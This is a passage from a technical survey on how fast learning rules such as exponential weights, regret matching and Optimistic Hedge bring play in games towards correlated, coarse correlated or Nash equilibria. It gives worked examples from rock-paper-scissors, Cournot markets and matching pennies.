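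The more serious practical weakness is probably that a Bayesian can be slow to adapt when the environment changes. After a long run of booms, its odds against the slump model can be so extreme that reversing them takes about as long as the run did, as with the mean-based player who stuck with A. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount, 1/t² in period t, to the weight of every model after each update, so that the learner never quite rules any of them out. With high probability, total regret then stays bounded if the environment doesn't change, and grows no faster than order ln T if it switches a few times among models on the list. In case the list omits the true model, they suggest running a no-regret rule in the background and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

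All of this depends on wealth compounding. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions and retail pricing, payoffs usually add up instead, so a slower learner earns less each period but doesn't go broke. A no-regret rule is then a reasonable default for an advertiser who bids thousands of times a day and knows little about how its rivals behave. A shop that changes its price once a day and sees only its own sales would probably do better with a rough or even slightly wrong prior than with a guarantee that takes 175 years to reach 0.05.

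## How fast average play approaches equilibrium

A regret bound applies to one player at a time and does not involve equilibrium. But when every player in a game has low regret, their joint record of play is close to an equilibrium of a weaker kind than Nash's, and the regret bounds limit how far from it the record can be at any date.

### Equilibria with a mediator

Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from some joint distribution and tells each player privately which action to take. Write a_i for the action recommended to player i, a_-i for everyone else's actions, u_i for player i's payoff and E for the average over the mediator's draws. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, told only its own action, can gain by replacing it. For every player i and every function f that maps recommended actions to substitutes,

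E[u_i(a_i, a_-i)] ≥ E[u_i(f(a_i), a_-i)].

A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to deter a player who opts out before hearing the recommendation. For every player i and every fixed action b,

E[u_i(a_i, a_-i)] ≥ E[u_i(b, a_-i)].

In the epsilon version of either definition, the right-hand side may exceed the left by up to epsilon. The function f can be "always play b", so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent. Dropping independence makes equilibria much easier to compute. Hartline notes that a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium even in two-player games whose Nash equilibria are intractable to compute.

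Hartline illustrates the differences with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie gives each player -6. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose evenly at random, tie a third of the time and average -2. Both average 0 if a mediator draws evenly from the six combinations without a tie and tells each player which move to make. A player told to play paper knows that the opponent is equally likely to play rock or scissors, so paper averages 0, rock -2.5 and scissors -3.5. Following the recommendation is therefore best, and the same holds for rock and scissors, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

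Now suppose the mediator uses only two combinations, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, with equal probability. Obeying still earns 0 on average. A player who opts out in advance earns 0 with rock, -3.5 with paper and -2.5 with scissors, so nobody gains by opting out and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play paper knows the opponent has scissors and would do better with rock, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

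### From regret to equilibrium

Learners need no mediator, because their own history can play that role. Suppose that after T rounds somebody picks one of those rounds at random and recommends to each player what it did then. A player who obeys earns its average payoff over the T rounds. A player who opts out for action b earns what b would have averaged against the same opposing moves. The gain from opting out is therefore

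(1/T) Σ [u_i(b, a_-i in round t) - u_i(a_i in round t, a_-i in round t)],

which is at most player i's regret. If every player's regret is at most epsilon, average play is an epsilon-coarse correlated equilibrium. Putting f(a_i) in place of b, and swap regret in place of regret, proves in the same way that average play is an epsilon-correlated equilibrium. Nothing is lost in the translation, because the largest gain from opting out is exactly the regret.

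Every rate from the previous section therefore applies here too. With ten actions each and full feedback, players using exponential weights reach a 0.05-coarse correlated equilibrium within about 3,700 rounds. This number doesn't depend on how many players there are, even though fifty players with ten actions each have 10^50 possible combinations of actions, because each player only has to control its own regret.

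Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that learning can lead to correlated equilibrium. Their players best-respond to calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a simpler procedure in 2000, called regret matching. A player calculates how much it would have gained by using each alternative in every past round where it played its most recent action. It divides each total by the number of rounds so far and switches to that alternative with a probability proportional to the result, or never if the result is negative.

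Suppose that after 100 rounds a player has chosen paper 40 times, and that rock would have earned 20 more points in those 40 rounds. The average gain is 0.2 per round, so with a proportionality constant of one fifth the player switches to rock with probability 0.04 and usually stays with paper. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows this rule, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but their theorem is about the limit, not the speed of approach. A simpler variant compares the player's payoff with what each fixed action would have earned and plays actions in proportion to the positive gains, which leads to coarse correlated equilibrium. Superhuman poker programs use methods developed from this variant.

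### Two players with opposed interests

Poker programs look for Nash equilibria, and in two-player zero-sum games they can find approximate ones by keeping both players' regret low. Let u(x, y) be what the column player pays the row player when they use strategies x and y. Let v be the row player's average payoff over T rounds, X and Y the two players' average strategies, and r1 and r2 their average regrets per round. By the definition of regret, no action would have earned the row player more than v + r1 per round against the column player's past play, so none earns more than that against Y. Similarly, no action by the column player would have held the row player below v - r2, so X guarantees the row player at least that much. The payoff u(X, Y) lies between these two bounds, so neither player can gain more than r1 + r2 by switching strategies, which makes (X, Y) an epsilon-Nash equilibrium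 with epsilon = r1 + r2.

In *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) credit the theorem to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. If both players have ten actions and use exponential weights, their average play takes about 14,700 rounds to reach a 0.05-Nash equilibrium, since the two players' regrets add up.

The argument needs a single number v that works for both players, and other games don't have one. If the rock-paper-scissors players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, neither has any regret, and each player's average strategy is half scissors and half paper. But if they drew independently from these average strategies, they would tie half the time and get an average payoff of -3, and either could gain 3 by switching to rock.

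### One learner for each action

That history also shows why low regret does not guarantee correlated equilibrium. If a player had played rock instead each time it chose paper, it would have turned every loss into a win, so its swap regret is 1 per round although its regret is 0.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret:

1. Run k copies of the rule, one for each action. Copy a learns what the player should do in place of a.
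2. In each round, every copy proposes probabilities for the k actions. Write the proposals as the rows of a k-by-k table.
3. Find the stationary distribution of the table, which is a set of probabilities p with the property that picking copy a with probability p_a and then following its proposal gives each action its probability under p.
4. Draw an action from p. Report the round's payoffs to each copy a, multiplied by p_a.

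Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and copy A proposes (0.9, 0.1) while copy B proposes (0.3, 0.7). The stationary distribution is (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If action A then yields a payoff of 1 and action B yields 0, copy A receives the report (0.75, 0) and copy B receives (0.25, 0).

Because p is the stationary distribution, playing a with probability p_a has the same effect as consulting copy a with probability p_a, so the copies' payoffs add up to the player's own. Copy a's low regret means that the player could not have gained much by substituting any other action for a. Summing the copies' regrets bounds the player's swap regret.

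With payoffs multiplied by p_a, copy a in effect plays only T_a rounds, where T_a is the sum of p_a over time. Its total regret is at most about 2 sqrt(T_a ln k). Because the T_a add up to T, the sum of these bounds is largest when the T_a are equal, so swap regret per round is at most 2 sqrt((k ln k)/T). Each copy must use a version of the rule that doesn't require T_a in advance. With ten actions, the bound guarantees a 0.05-correlated equilibrium after about 37,000 rounds, ten times as many as for the coarse kind. The extra rounds also give a player protection against an opponent who plans ahead.

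The factor k is a serious problem when actions are complicated plans. A player who chooses between two moves in each of 100 situations has 2^100 plans, or about 10^30. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023), and Peng and Rubinstein, in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023), concurrently found a way around this.

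Their construction uses d copies of a no-regret rule that work at different speeds. The fastest copy updates every round and restarts every M rounds, where M is large enough for its regret to fall to a small number delta. The next copy holds each of its strategies for M rounds, the one after that for M² rounds, and so on, so a full run takes M^d rounds. In each round the player follows one of the d copies, chosen at random. While a slow copy holds its strategy, swapping its actions for others earns at most what the best fixed action would earn over that stretch, and the next faster copy earns within delta of that. The gain from swapping is therefore at most delta plus the difference between the two copies' payoffs. When these gains are averaged over all the copies, the differences cancel except at the two ends, so swap regret is at most delta + 1/d.

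The number of actions k now affects the bound only through M, which grows like ln k. For the player with 2^100 plans and a target of 0.3, four copies with delta = 0.05 need about 10^20 rounds, compared with more than 10^33 for Blum and Mansour's method. But a smaller target requires more copies, and the run length grows exponentially with the number of copies. For ten actions and a target of 0.05, the new method's bound exceeds 10^120 rounds, compared with 37,000 for Blum and Mansour's. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) shows that, in general and ignoring smaller factors, Blum and Mansour's method needs roughly k/epsilon² rounds and the new method roughly (ln k)^(1/epsilon).

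Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that a learner facing an adversary needs a number of rounds that grows either about as fast as k/epsilon² or exponentially in some power of 1/epsilon. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* extends this limit to games with sequential moves, where some adversary keeps any learner's swap regret from falling faster than about 1/(ln T)^6. The new method therefore matters mainly for theory. It shows that learners can reach a rough approximation to a correlated equilibrium without trying every plan, but it still takes far more rounds than people or firms could play.

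### When everyone learns the same way

The T^(-1/2) rate comes from payoffs that are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Payoffs in a game are more predictable, because an action's expected payoff changes only when the opponents change their strategies. If the opponents use exponential weights with a learning rate eta, their strategies shift by an amount of order eta in each round, so the latest payoffs are a good forecast of the next ones.

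Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast (Hedge is another name for exponential weights). It counts the latest payoff twice, once as history and once as a prediction, so that the probability of action a in round t + 1 is proportional to

exp( eta [ u(a, 1) + ... + u(a, t) + u(a, t) ] ).

If two actions are tied at 10 points and scored 0.6 and 0.4 in the last round, the player acts as though the totals were 10.6 and 10.4.

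In 2015 Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues showed why this helps. They bounded a player's total regret by three terms:

total regret ≤ (ln k)/eta + eta × (sum of squared changes in its payoffs) - (c/eta) × (sum of squared changes in its strategy),

where c is a constant. The middle term is the cost of wrong forecasts. The last is a credit that the player earns by moving. But one player's payoffs change only because other players move, so the costs to one player come with credits to the others. Adding up over n players, the credits cover the costs if eta is below a number of order 1/n, and the sum of everyone's total regret never exceeds n (ln k)/eta however long the game lasts. For two players with opposed interests, that sum is T times the distance from Nash equilibrium, so the distance falls like 1/T instead of T^(-1/2).

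In other games this isn't enough, because a player who adapts well can beat every fixed action and so have negative regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* that one player's large negative regret can then offset another's large positive regret. To bound each player's regret separately, Syrgkanis and colleagues drop the credits and use the fact that payoffs change by at most order eta per round. The cost term is then of order eta³ T. Balancing it against (ln k)/eta gives a learning rate of order T^(-1/4) and total regret of order T^(1/4) for each player, or T^(-3/4) per round.

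The bounds have since improved a good deal, most of all in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Rule | Each player's total regret after T rounds, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic rules such as Optimistic Hedge | sqrt(n) (ln k) T^(1/4) |
| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | (ln k)^(5/6) T^(1/6) |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | n (ln k) (ln T)^4 |
| 2025 | Cautious optimism | n (ln k)² ln T |
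| August 2026 | Forecasts from layered moving averages | n^21 (ln k)^4 |
| September 2026 | Forecasts from discounted trends | n³ (ln k)² |
| September 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | sqrt(n) (ln k) ln T |
| September 2026 | Regret matching with a forecast | sqrt(n) ln k |
| November 2026 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | k ln k |
| November 2026 | Optimistic Hedge with an adaptive learning rate | sqrt(n) ln k |

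*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) improves the analysis of Optimistic Hedge without changing the algorithm. When every player uses it, payoffs change slowly, the changes themselves change slowly, and so on through many orders, which makes payoffs far more predictable than the original analysis assumed. The paper's bound on the distance from coarse correlated equilibrium falls almost as fast as 1/T, but it includes a factor of (ln T)^4. For two players with ten actions each, and with the unstated constant set to 1, it becomes tighter than the bound for plain exponential weights only after about 700 billion rounds.

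In August 2026, Liu and colleagues settled an open question by proving that total regret can stay bounded forever. Their players forecast from the trend in payoffs, the trend in that trend and so on, with as many layers as there are players. With n players, computing these trends from raw differences can magnify fluctuations by a factor of 2^n, or about 1,000 for ten players. Replacing the raw differences with moving averages keeps the factor below 2.72. In *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently reached a similar result with a different forecast and a smaller bound.

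Simpler rules soon achieved similar guarantees. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) modifies regret matching by using the last round's payoffs to scale each action's weight up or down. If every player uses this rule, no player's total regret ever exceeds 96 sqrt(n) (2 + ln k).

Optimistic Hedge itself took longer to analyze. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that its total regret is at most of order ln T. A follow-up, *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), proved a bound that does not depend on T. That proof shows only that such a bound exists, not how it depends on the size of the game.

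Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, found that the speed depends on the number of players. With two players and a learning rate of order 1/k, total regret stays below order k ln k. With three players and the same learning rate, there are games with many actions in which some player's regret grows in proportion to T. Optimism can raise regret when payoffs fluctuate quickly, because the last payoff then predicts the next one poorly. In their calculation, small fluctuations that repeat every seven rounds or more lower a player's regret, while those that repeat every five rounds or fewer raise it. Two players with a low learning rate produce only slow cycles, so Dagan and colleagues design a game in which one group of actions drives another at twice the speed, and that group drives the next. After enough doublings the cycle takes four rounds, and a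 third player who reacts to it loses steadily. The game is contrived, but it rules out a general guarantee of low regret for three players at this learning rate.

A variable learning rate avoids the problem. In *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026), each player learns more slowly when it is doing much better than its benchmark. This seems to go against the player's own interest, but it prevents the large negative regrets that can hide another player's losses. Ha and Luo used ChatGPT 6 Pro to find the rule, and the model wrote the first version of the proof. The resulting bound, 5,120 sqrt(n) ln k, does not depend on T and grows only mildly with the size of the game. Ha and Luo leave open whether the bound is the best possible.

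These constants matter when applying the results. For two players with ten actions, Soleymani and Piliouras's bound on total regret is about 584. The guarantees compare as follows.

| Target regret per round | Plain exponential weights | Soleymani and Piliouras's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,700 rounds | 11,700 rounds |
| 0.01 | 92,000 rounds | 58,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 9.2 million rounds | 584,000 rounds |

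The faster rule has the better guarantee only after about 37,000 rounds, or about 30 million with Ha and Luo's larger constant. Actual play may well converge faster than any of these bounds.

Bounds on swap regret have improved in a similar way. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, showed that total swap regret can grow as slowly as ln T when all players use the same rule. Their bound is of order n k^(5/2) ln T, so with two players, ten actions and a constant of 1 it becomes smaller than Blum and Mansour's after about 800,000 rounds. According to Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, Taira Tsuchiya then proved a bound that grows more slowly than ln T, and in September 2026 Tung Mai proved one that does not depend on T. These bounds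 still grow as a power of the number of actions, which makes them too large to be useful when the actions are plans for a sequential game. For those games Pollatos and Marchesi allow only substitutions that are linear in the player's plan, and get total regret of order ln T with a rule that runs in reasonable time.

Recent proofs have settled how both regret and swap regret depend on T when everyone learns the same way. They require every player to follow the prescribed rule and to see, after each round, the exact expected payoff of every action against the opponents' randomised strategies. Real players see only the actions their opponents happened to take, which vary by chance even when nobody's strategy changes, so the forecast errors no longer shrink with the learning rate. A program that computes an equilibrium by playing against itself can easily meet these conditions, but two rival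 shops can't. Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard for players whose opponents don't cooperate, but its guarantee against arbitrary opponents needs about 200 times as many rounds as plain exponential weights to reach a low target. For bidders and sellers in a market, the T^(-1/2) rate is probably still the right one to assume.

### Private information

Each bidder in the sealed-bid auction has a private value that changes from one auction to the next. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) handles this by replacing each bidder with a population that has one member for every possible value. In each round, a random draw selects one member of each population to play the auction, so private information becomes randomness about which opponents a member meets.

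A joint distribution of bidding strategies is a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium if no member of any population gains by switching to a fixed bid. For every bidder i, value v and bid b,

E[u_i | value v] ≥ E[u_i when i bids b | value v].

If each member uses a no-regret rule, average play approaches the set of these equilibria with probability one. Each bidder needs to observe only its own payoff, so the bidders need no shared prior and no knowledge of how the others' values are distributed. This is useful even where economists are willing to assume a prior, because when bidders' values come from different distributions, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction solves a differential equation that usually has no explicit solution. Hartline and colleagues then used the result to bound the social welfare that learners achieve.

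Their theorem is about the limit, and learning separately for each value is slow. A bidder with 100 equally likely values uses each one in only 1 percent of auctions. With ten possible bids, reaching a regret of 0.05 for every value would take about 370,000 auctions, compared with 3,700 for a bidder with a single value, and around 6.4 million if the bidder sees only its own payoffs. A bidder who learns the rivals' bids after each auction can learn much faster, because it can work out what every bid would have earned at every value and update all 100 learners at once.

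### What the average leaves out

The set of coarse correlated equilibria is often large, and low regret doesn't determine which of them the players approach. Any mixture of two coarse correlated equilibria is also one. In the rock-paper-scissors game, each player's average payoff is -2 in the Nash equilibrium and 0 when the mediator picks one of the six untied combinations with equal probability, so every average payoff between -2 and 0 is consistent with players who have no regret. To predict payoffs, a modeller also needs to know the learning rule and the starting point.

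Some members of the set describe odd behaviour. In the history that alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each player loses every second round to a move it could easily have foreseen. Players with low swap regret would not do this, but they can still miss patterns that depend on the date or the previous round.

The guarantee also covers the whole history of play, not current play. Hartline has two players take turns best-responding to each other in the same game. They go from rock against scissors to rock against paper, then scissors against paper, scissors against rock, paper against rock, paper against scissors, and back to the start. Each cycle uses all six untied combinations equally often, so their average play is a correlated equilibrium and neither player has any swap regret. But their current play never settles, and each player chooses a single action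 with certainty in every round, so someone who took over one side and knew the pattern could win every round.

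## When play itself settles at a Nash equilibrium

Rivals' current output affects a firm's profit, so it matters whether current play settles. That depends on the game, the learning rule and how far the players move at each step.

### Four firms that overshoot

Suppose n firms in a Cournot market sell the same product, the price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce R in total earns q(1 - R - q), which is largest at q = (1 - R)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, every firm produces 1/(n + 1).

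Now suppose each firm best-responds every round to what the others produced in the previous round. If every firm produces e more than its equilibrium output, each firm's rivals together produce (n - 1)e too much, so in the next round it produces (n - 1)e/2 too little. The common error is therefore multiplied by -(n - 1)/2 every round. With two firms, the error halves and changes sign each round, so play converges to the equilibrium. With three firms that start at zero, each firm's output keeps alternating between 1/2 and zero. With four firms, any common error grows by half each round until output reaches zero, after which each firm's output also alternates between zero and 1/2.

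Smaller movements fix this. A firm can move its output by a fixed step times the slope of its profit, which in this market is the price minus its own output. Each round then multiplies the common error by 1 - (n + 1) × step. For two firms that start at zero with a step of 0.25, the error falls from 0.333 to 0.083, 0.021 and 0.005 over three rounds. At that point, either firm could gain less than 0.0001 by changing its output, compared with an equilibrium profit of 0.111.

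The step must shrink as the number of firms n grows, because play diverges when the step exceeds 2/(n + 1). Ten firms using a step of 0.25 would multiply their common error by -1.75 each round. With a step of 0.1 their play converges, but differences between the firms shrink by only 10 percent a round and take about 22 rounds to fall by a factor of ten.

### A spiral in matching pennies

In matching pennies, a small learning rate is not enough to make play settle at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both players use exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1. After each round, each player sees the expected payoffs of heads and tails against the other's current probabilities. The player who wants to match starts by playing heads with probability 0.51, and the other starts with probability 0.50.

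The two players' log odds of heads (the logarithm of the probability of heads divided by that of tails) can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a plane, with the equilibrium at the centre. Near the centre, each player's log odds change by an amount proportional to the other's log odds, so the point moves at a right angle to the line joining it to the centre. Each move is about 4.8 percent as long as that line, so by Pythagoras the point's distance from the centre grows by about 0.11 percent a round.

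The point circles the equilibrium about once every 130 rounds, and its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 610 rounds. After about 1,800 rounds, each player's probability of heads swings between roughly 0.42 and 0.58. Each player's average probability over those rounds is within about 0.001 of 0.50 because the swings cancel. A lower learning rate slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

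Optimistic Hedge counts the latest payoff twice. With the same learning rate, this makes the distance to equilibrium halve about every 610 rounds instead of doubling.

The two games differ in how a player's own choice affects its payoff. A Cournot firm's marginal profit falls as it produces more, so a firm that produces too much has reason to cut back whatever its rivals do. In matching pennies, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probability of playing heads, so a player at 0.58 has no reason to return to 0.50 unless its rival's play gives it one.

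### Rules that cannot always arrive

The lack of incentive to move towards equilibrium is a general problem for equilibria in which players randomise. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) uses it to prove a theorem about uncoupled rules, in which a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoffs. A firm that knows its own costs and sees its rivals' output, but not their costs, can only use an uncoupled rule.

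One of their examples has three players in a ring, each with two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player. In the base game's equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 0.50. Each player's equilibrium probabilities make the previous player indifferent between its two actions, so they depend on the previous player's payoffs and not on the player's own. If one of player 3's payoffs rises from 1 to about 1.08, player 1 plays its first action with probability 0.52 in the new equilibrium, while the others stay at 0.50.

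A rule that always reaches equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games and it cannot see player 3's, so the rule must also leave it at rest at 0.52 in the base game, where 0.52 is not the equilibrium probability. The same holds for every player and every nearby probability, so no player's own error moves it back toward equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell show that in such a system at least one kind of deviation does not die out, so the equilibrium cannot attract play from all nearby points.

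The argument assumes nothing about rationality, so it also applies to cleverer players. It does assume that strategies adjust smoothly and that the adjustment depends on the past only through current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium, as their regret matching does. They suggest, half seriously, a conservation law for coordination, under which coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the way players adjust.

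*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some games, no rule that moves continuously and without randomness from the current strategies to the next ones can bring play to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point and keep it there, even if players know each other's payoffs. The paper's example is a relative of rock-paper-scissors with three actions per player, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. If play from every starting point flowed into the loop and stayed there, the loop would have to share the basic shape of that space. It cannot, because the loop has a hole in the middle and the space has no holes. So under any such rule, play from some starting points will cycle, settle somewhere else or leave an equilibrium it had reached.

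The obstacle remains even if approximate equilibria are allowed. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues find numerically that the result holds for any epsilon up to about 0.09 and survives small changes to the game's payoffs. For exact equilibria, however, the result depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. In any game without such coincidences, players could pick one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, slowing down as their incentives to deviate vanish. This meets the mathematical requirement, but the players would have to find the equilibrium before they started.

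Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, consider a learner with vanishing swap regret whose opponent responds only gradually to small differences in payoff. They construct games in which average play stays a fixed distance from every Nash equilibrium. Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, but learners all react to the same past play, so each learner's move gives information about the others' moves, and a learner with low swap regret uses it.

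### Trial and error, and what it costs

Players who randomise and keep some memory can get round these theorems. In the 2000s Dean Foster and Peyton Young developed rules in which a player keeps a strategy for a while, tests whether another would have done clearly better, and if so draws a new one at random. Play is then near a Nash equilibrium most of the time, because players keep searching until nobody has a reason to change strategy.

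Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to settle at a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, if the game has one. A player repeats its action if no one changed action between those two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium two rounds in a row, they keep playing it.

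Play can take a very long time to settle this way. With two players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, random choices land on the equilibrium about once in 100 rounds, and do so twice in a row about once in 10,000 rounds. With five players, they do so twice in a row about once in 10 billion rounds. This is exhaustive search, and it is hard to believe that a firm would respond to a slightly disappointing price by drawing another at random.

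Better search would not remove the difficulty in general, because uncoupled players have to exchange information before they can find an equilibrium. Each player initially knows only its own payoffs and can tell the others about them only through its actions. A choice among N actions conveys at most log₂ N bits, so if finding an equilibrium requires the players to exchange B bits, it takes at least about B/(log₂ N) rounds, up to a factor of the number of players. Hart and Mansour used this argument in *How Long to Equilibrium?* to show that the number of rounds can be exponential in the number of players, for both pure and mixed equilibria. For correlated equilibrium, the number of bits grows only polynomially.

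Their bound for mixed equilibria does not cover approximate equilibria. As *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out, the bound uses a game whose exact equilibrium probabilities take exponentially long to write down, and an approximate equilibrium does not require them. Babichenko and Rubinstein's *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves a bound for the approximate case. For some fixed epsilon, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even when each has only two actions. With two players, the number of rounds grows at least as a power of N, the number of actions per player.

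Their proof builds a game from a path through a very large network. Each player has half of the information needed to follow the path from one point to the next. The payoffs reward the players for reporting their halves correctly and for agreeing on a fixed point of a function built from the path, so any approximate equilibrium reveals where the path ends. The players must communicate a lot to find the end, so they must also communicate a lot to find an approximate equilibrium.

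In *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), Mika Göös and Aviad Rubinstein raised the two-player bound to almost N² bits. Each player's payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than reveal their tables to each other, one action at a time.

These bounds need no unproved assumption, but they hold only for small epsilon. According to Babichenko and Rubinstein, two players can reach an epsilon of about 0.382 with very little communication, though that is a poor approximation when payoffs range from 0 to 1. They also note that checking a proposed equilibrium takes hardly any communication, whatever the size of the game. An outsider who knew an equilibrium could announce it, and each player could confirm that it had no reason to deviate.

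Even players who shared their payoff tables would have to compute the equilibrium. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that this is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. Solving a PPAD problem is like starting at one dead end in a maze of corridors that never branch and looking for another. A second dead end must exist, but it may be exponentially far away. If, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method solves all such problems, then no learning rule whose rounds take little computation can quickly reach a precise equilibrium in every game, because a single computer could simulate all the players.

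For two players and a fixed epsilon, the computation is easier, but the best known general method still takes a number of steps that grows roughly like N^(log N), again with a constant in the exponent that depends on epsilon. These are all worst-case results.

### Games in which play settles

The useful guarantees hold for restricted classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, among others. In both, players can infer something about each other's payoffs from their own.

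In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly a player's gain whenever only that player changes its action. The Cournot market above is a potential game. If its firms take turns instead of moving together, each best response raises the potential and play settles for any number of firms. Three firms that start at zero and move in order produce 0.258, 0.270 and 0.236 after three turns each, close to the equilibrium output of 0.25.

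The potential also gives a finite-time guarantee. If players move one at a time and switch only when they gain more than epsilon, each switch raises the potential by more than epsilon. Switching must therefore stop within (range of the potential)/epsilon moves, after which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching. If the potential ranges from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.05 allows at most 20 switches. Reaching an exact equilibrium can take exponentially many moves, because the last improvements can be tiny.

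The Cournot market is also a monotone game. In such games, if players move from any set of strategies to any other, the change in each player's strategy times the change in the slope of its payoff, summed over players, is never positive. In the Cournot market this sum is strictly negative, and its magnitude is at least the sum of the squared changes in output. This is why small steps converged geometrically, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In a zero-sum game the sum is exactly zero, so plain steps circle or spiral out, and players need some form of prediction. In 2022 Yang Cai, Argyris Oikonomou and Weiqiang Zheng proved that, in all smooth monotone games, gradient steps with a prediction bring current play within order T^(-1/2) of equilibrium after T rounds.

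Harmonic games are in a sense the opposite of potential games. At every combination of actions, the gains and losses players would get from switching, suitably weighted, add up to zero. Matching pennies is harmonic, since the loser would gain 1 by switching and the winner would lose 1. Every game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a mild condition optimistic rules, including Optimistic Hedge, converge geometrically in harmonic games with any number of players. The exponent contains the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes convergence about four times as slow. The paper also proves that in harmonic games where payoffs are sums over pairs of players, rules without the prediction move away from equilibrium at a geometric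 rate, as in the spiral above.

### Rules that never forget

A geometric rate can be useless if the distance to equilibrium shrinks by only a tiny proportion each round. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) shows how slow convergence can be in a zero-sum game with two actions per player. The row player chooses between a safe action, which always loses about 1/2, and a gamble, which loses 0 if the column player picks A and 1 if the column player picks B. The column player gains whatever the row player loses. Against the safe action, A earns the column player a tiny amount delta more than B. In equilibrium, the row player nearly always plays the safe action and the column player mixes about evenly between A and B.

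Suppose both use Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate and start at 50:50.

1. The row player gambles often at first, so the column player moves towards B, and the row player retreats to the safe action.
2. A is now better for the column player, but only by delta a round, so B's lead takes on the order of 1/delta rounds to wear off. All this time the safe action beats the gamble by a clear margin, and its lead grows to the order of 1/delta points.
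3. The column player's mix reaches the equilibrium. As it moves past it, the row player ought to start gambling, but the safe action's lead is so large that it takes another 1/delta rounds or so to work off. Meanwhile the column player goes far beyond its equilibrium mix.

If delta is one in a million, current play can still be a substantial distance from equilibrium after a million rounds. Delta can be arbitrarily small, so no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold for this rule. Cai and colleagues prove the same for a family of rules that respond to total past payoffs, and conjecture that a falling learning rate would not help. But the average play of Optimistic Hedge comes within order 1/T of equilibrium after T rounds in every zero-sum game.

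Optimistic gradient steps avoid this problem because they adjust the current probabilities instead of recomputing them from the full record. A player who already plays safe with probability one cannot raise that probability, so further evidence does not accumulate. Current play then gets within order T^(-1/2) of equilibrium, with a constant that depends on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs but not on anything like delta. This may also explain why, in poker, a version of regret matching that resets negative totals to zero performs far better in practice than the original, although their regret guarantees are similar.

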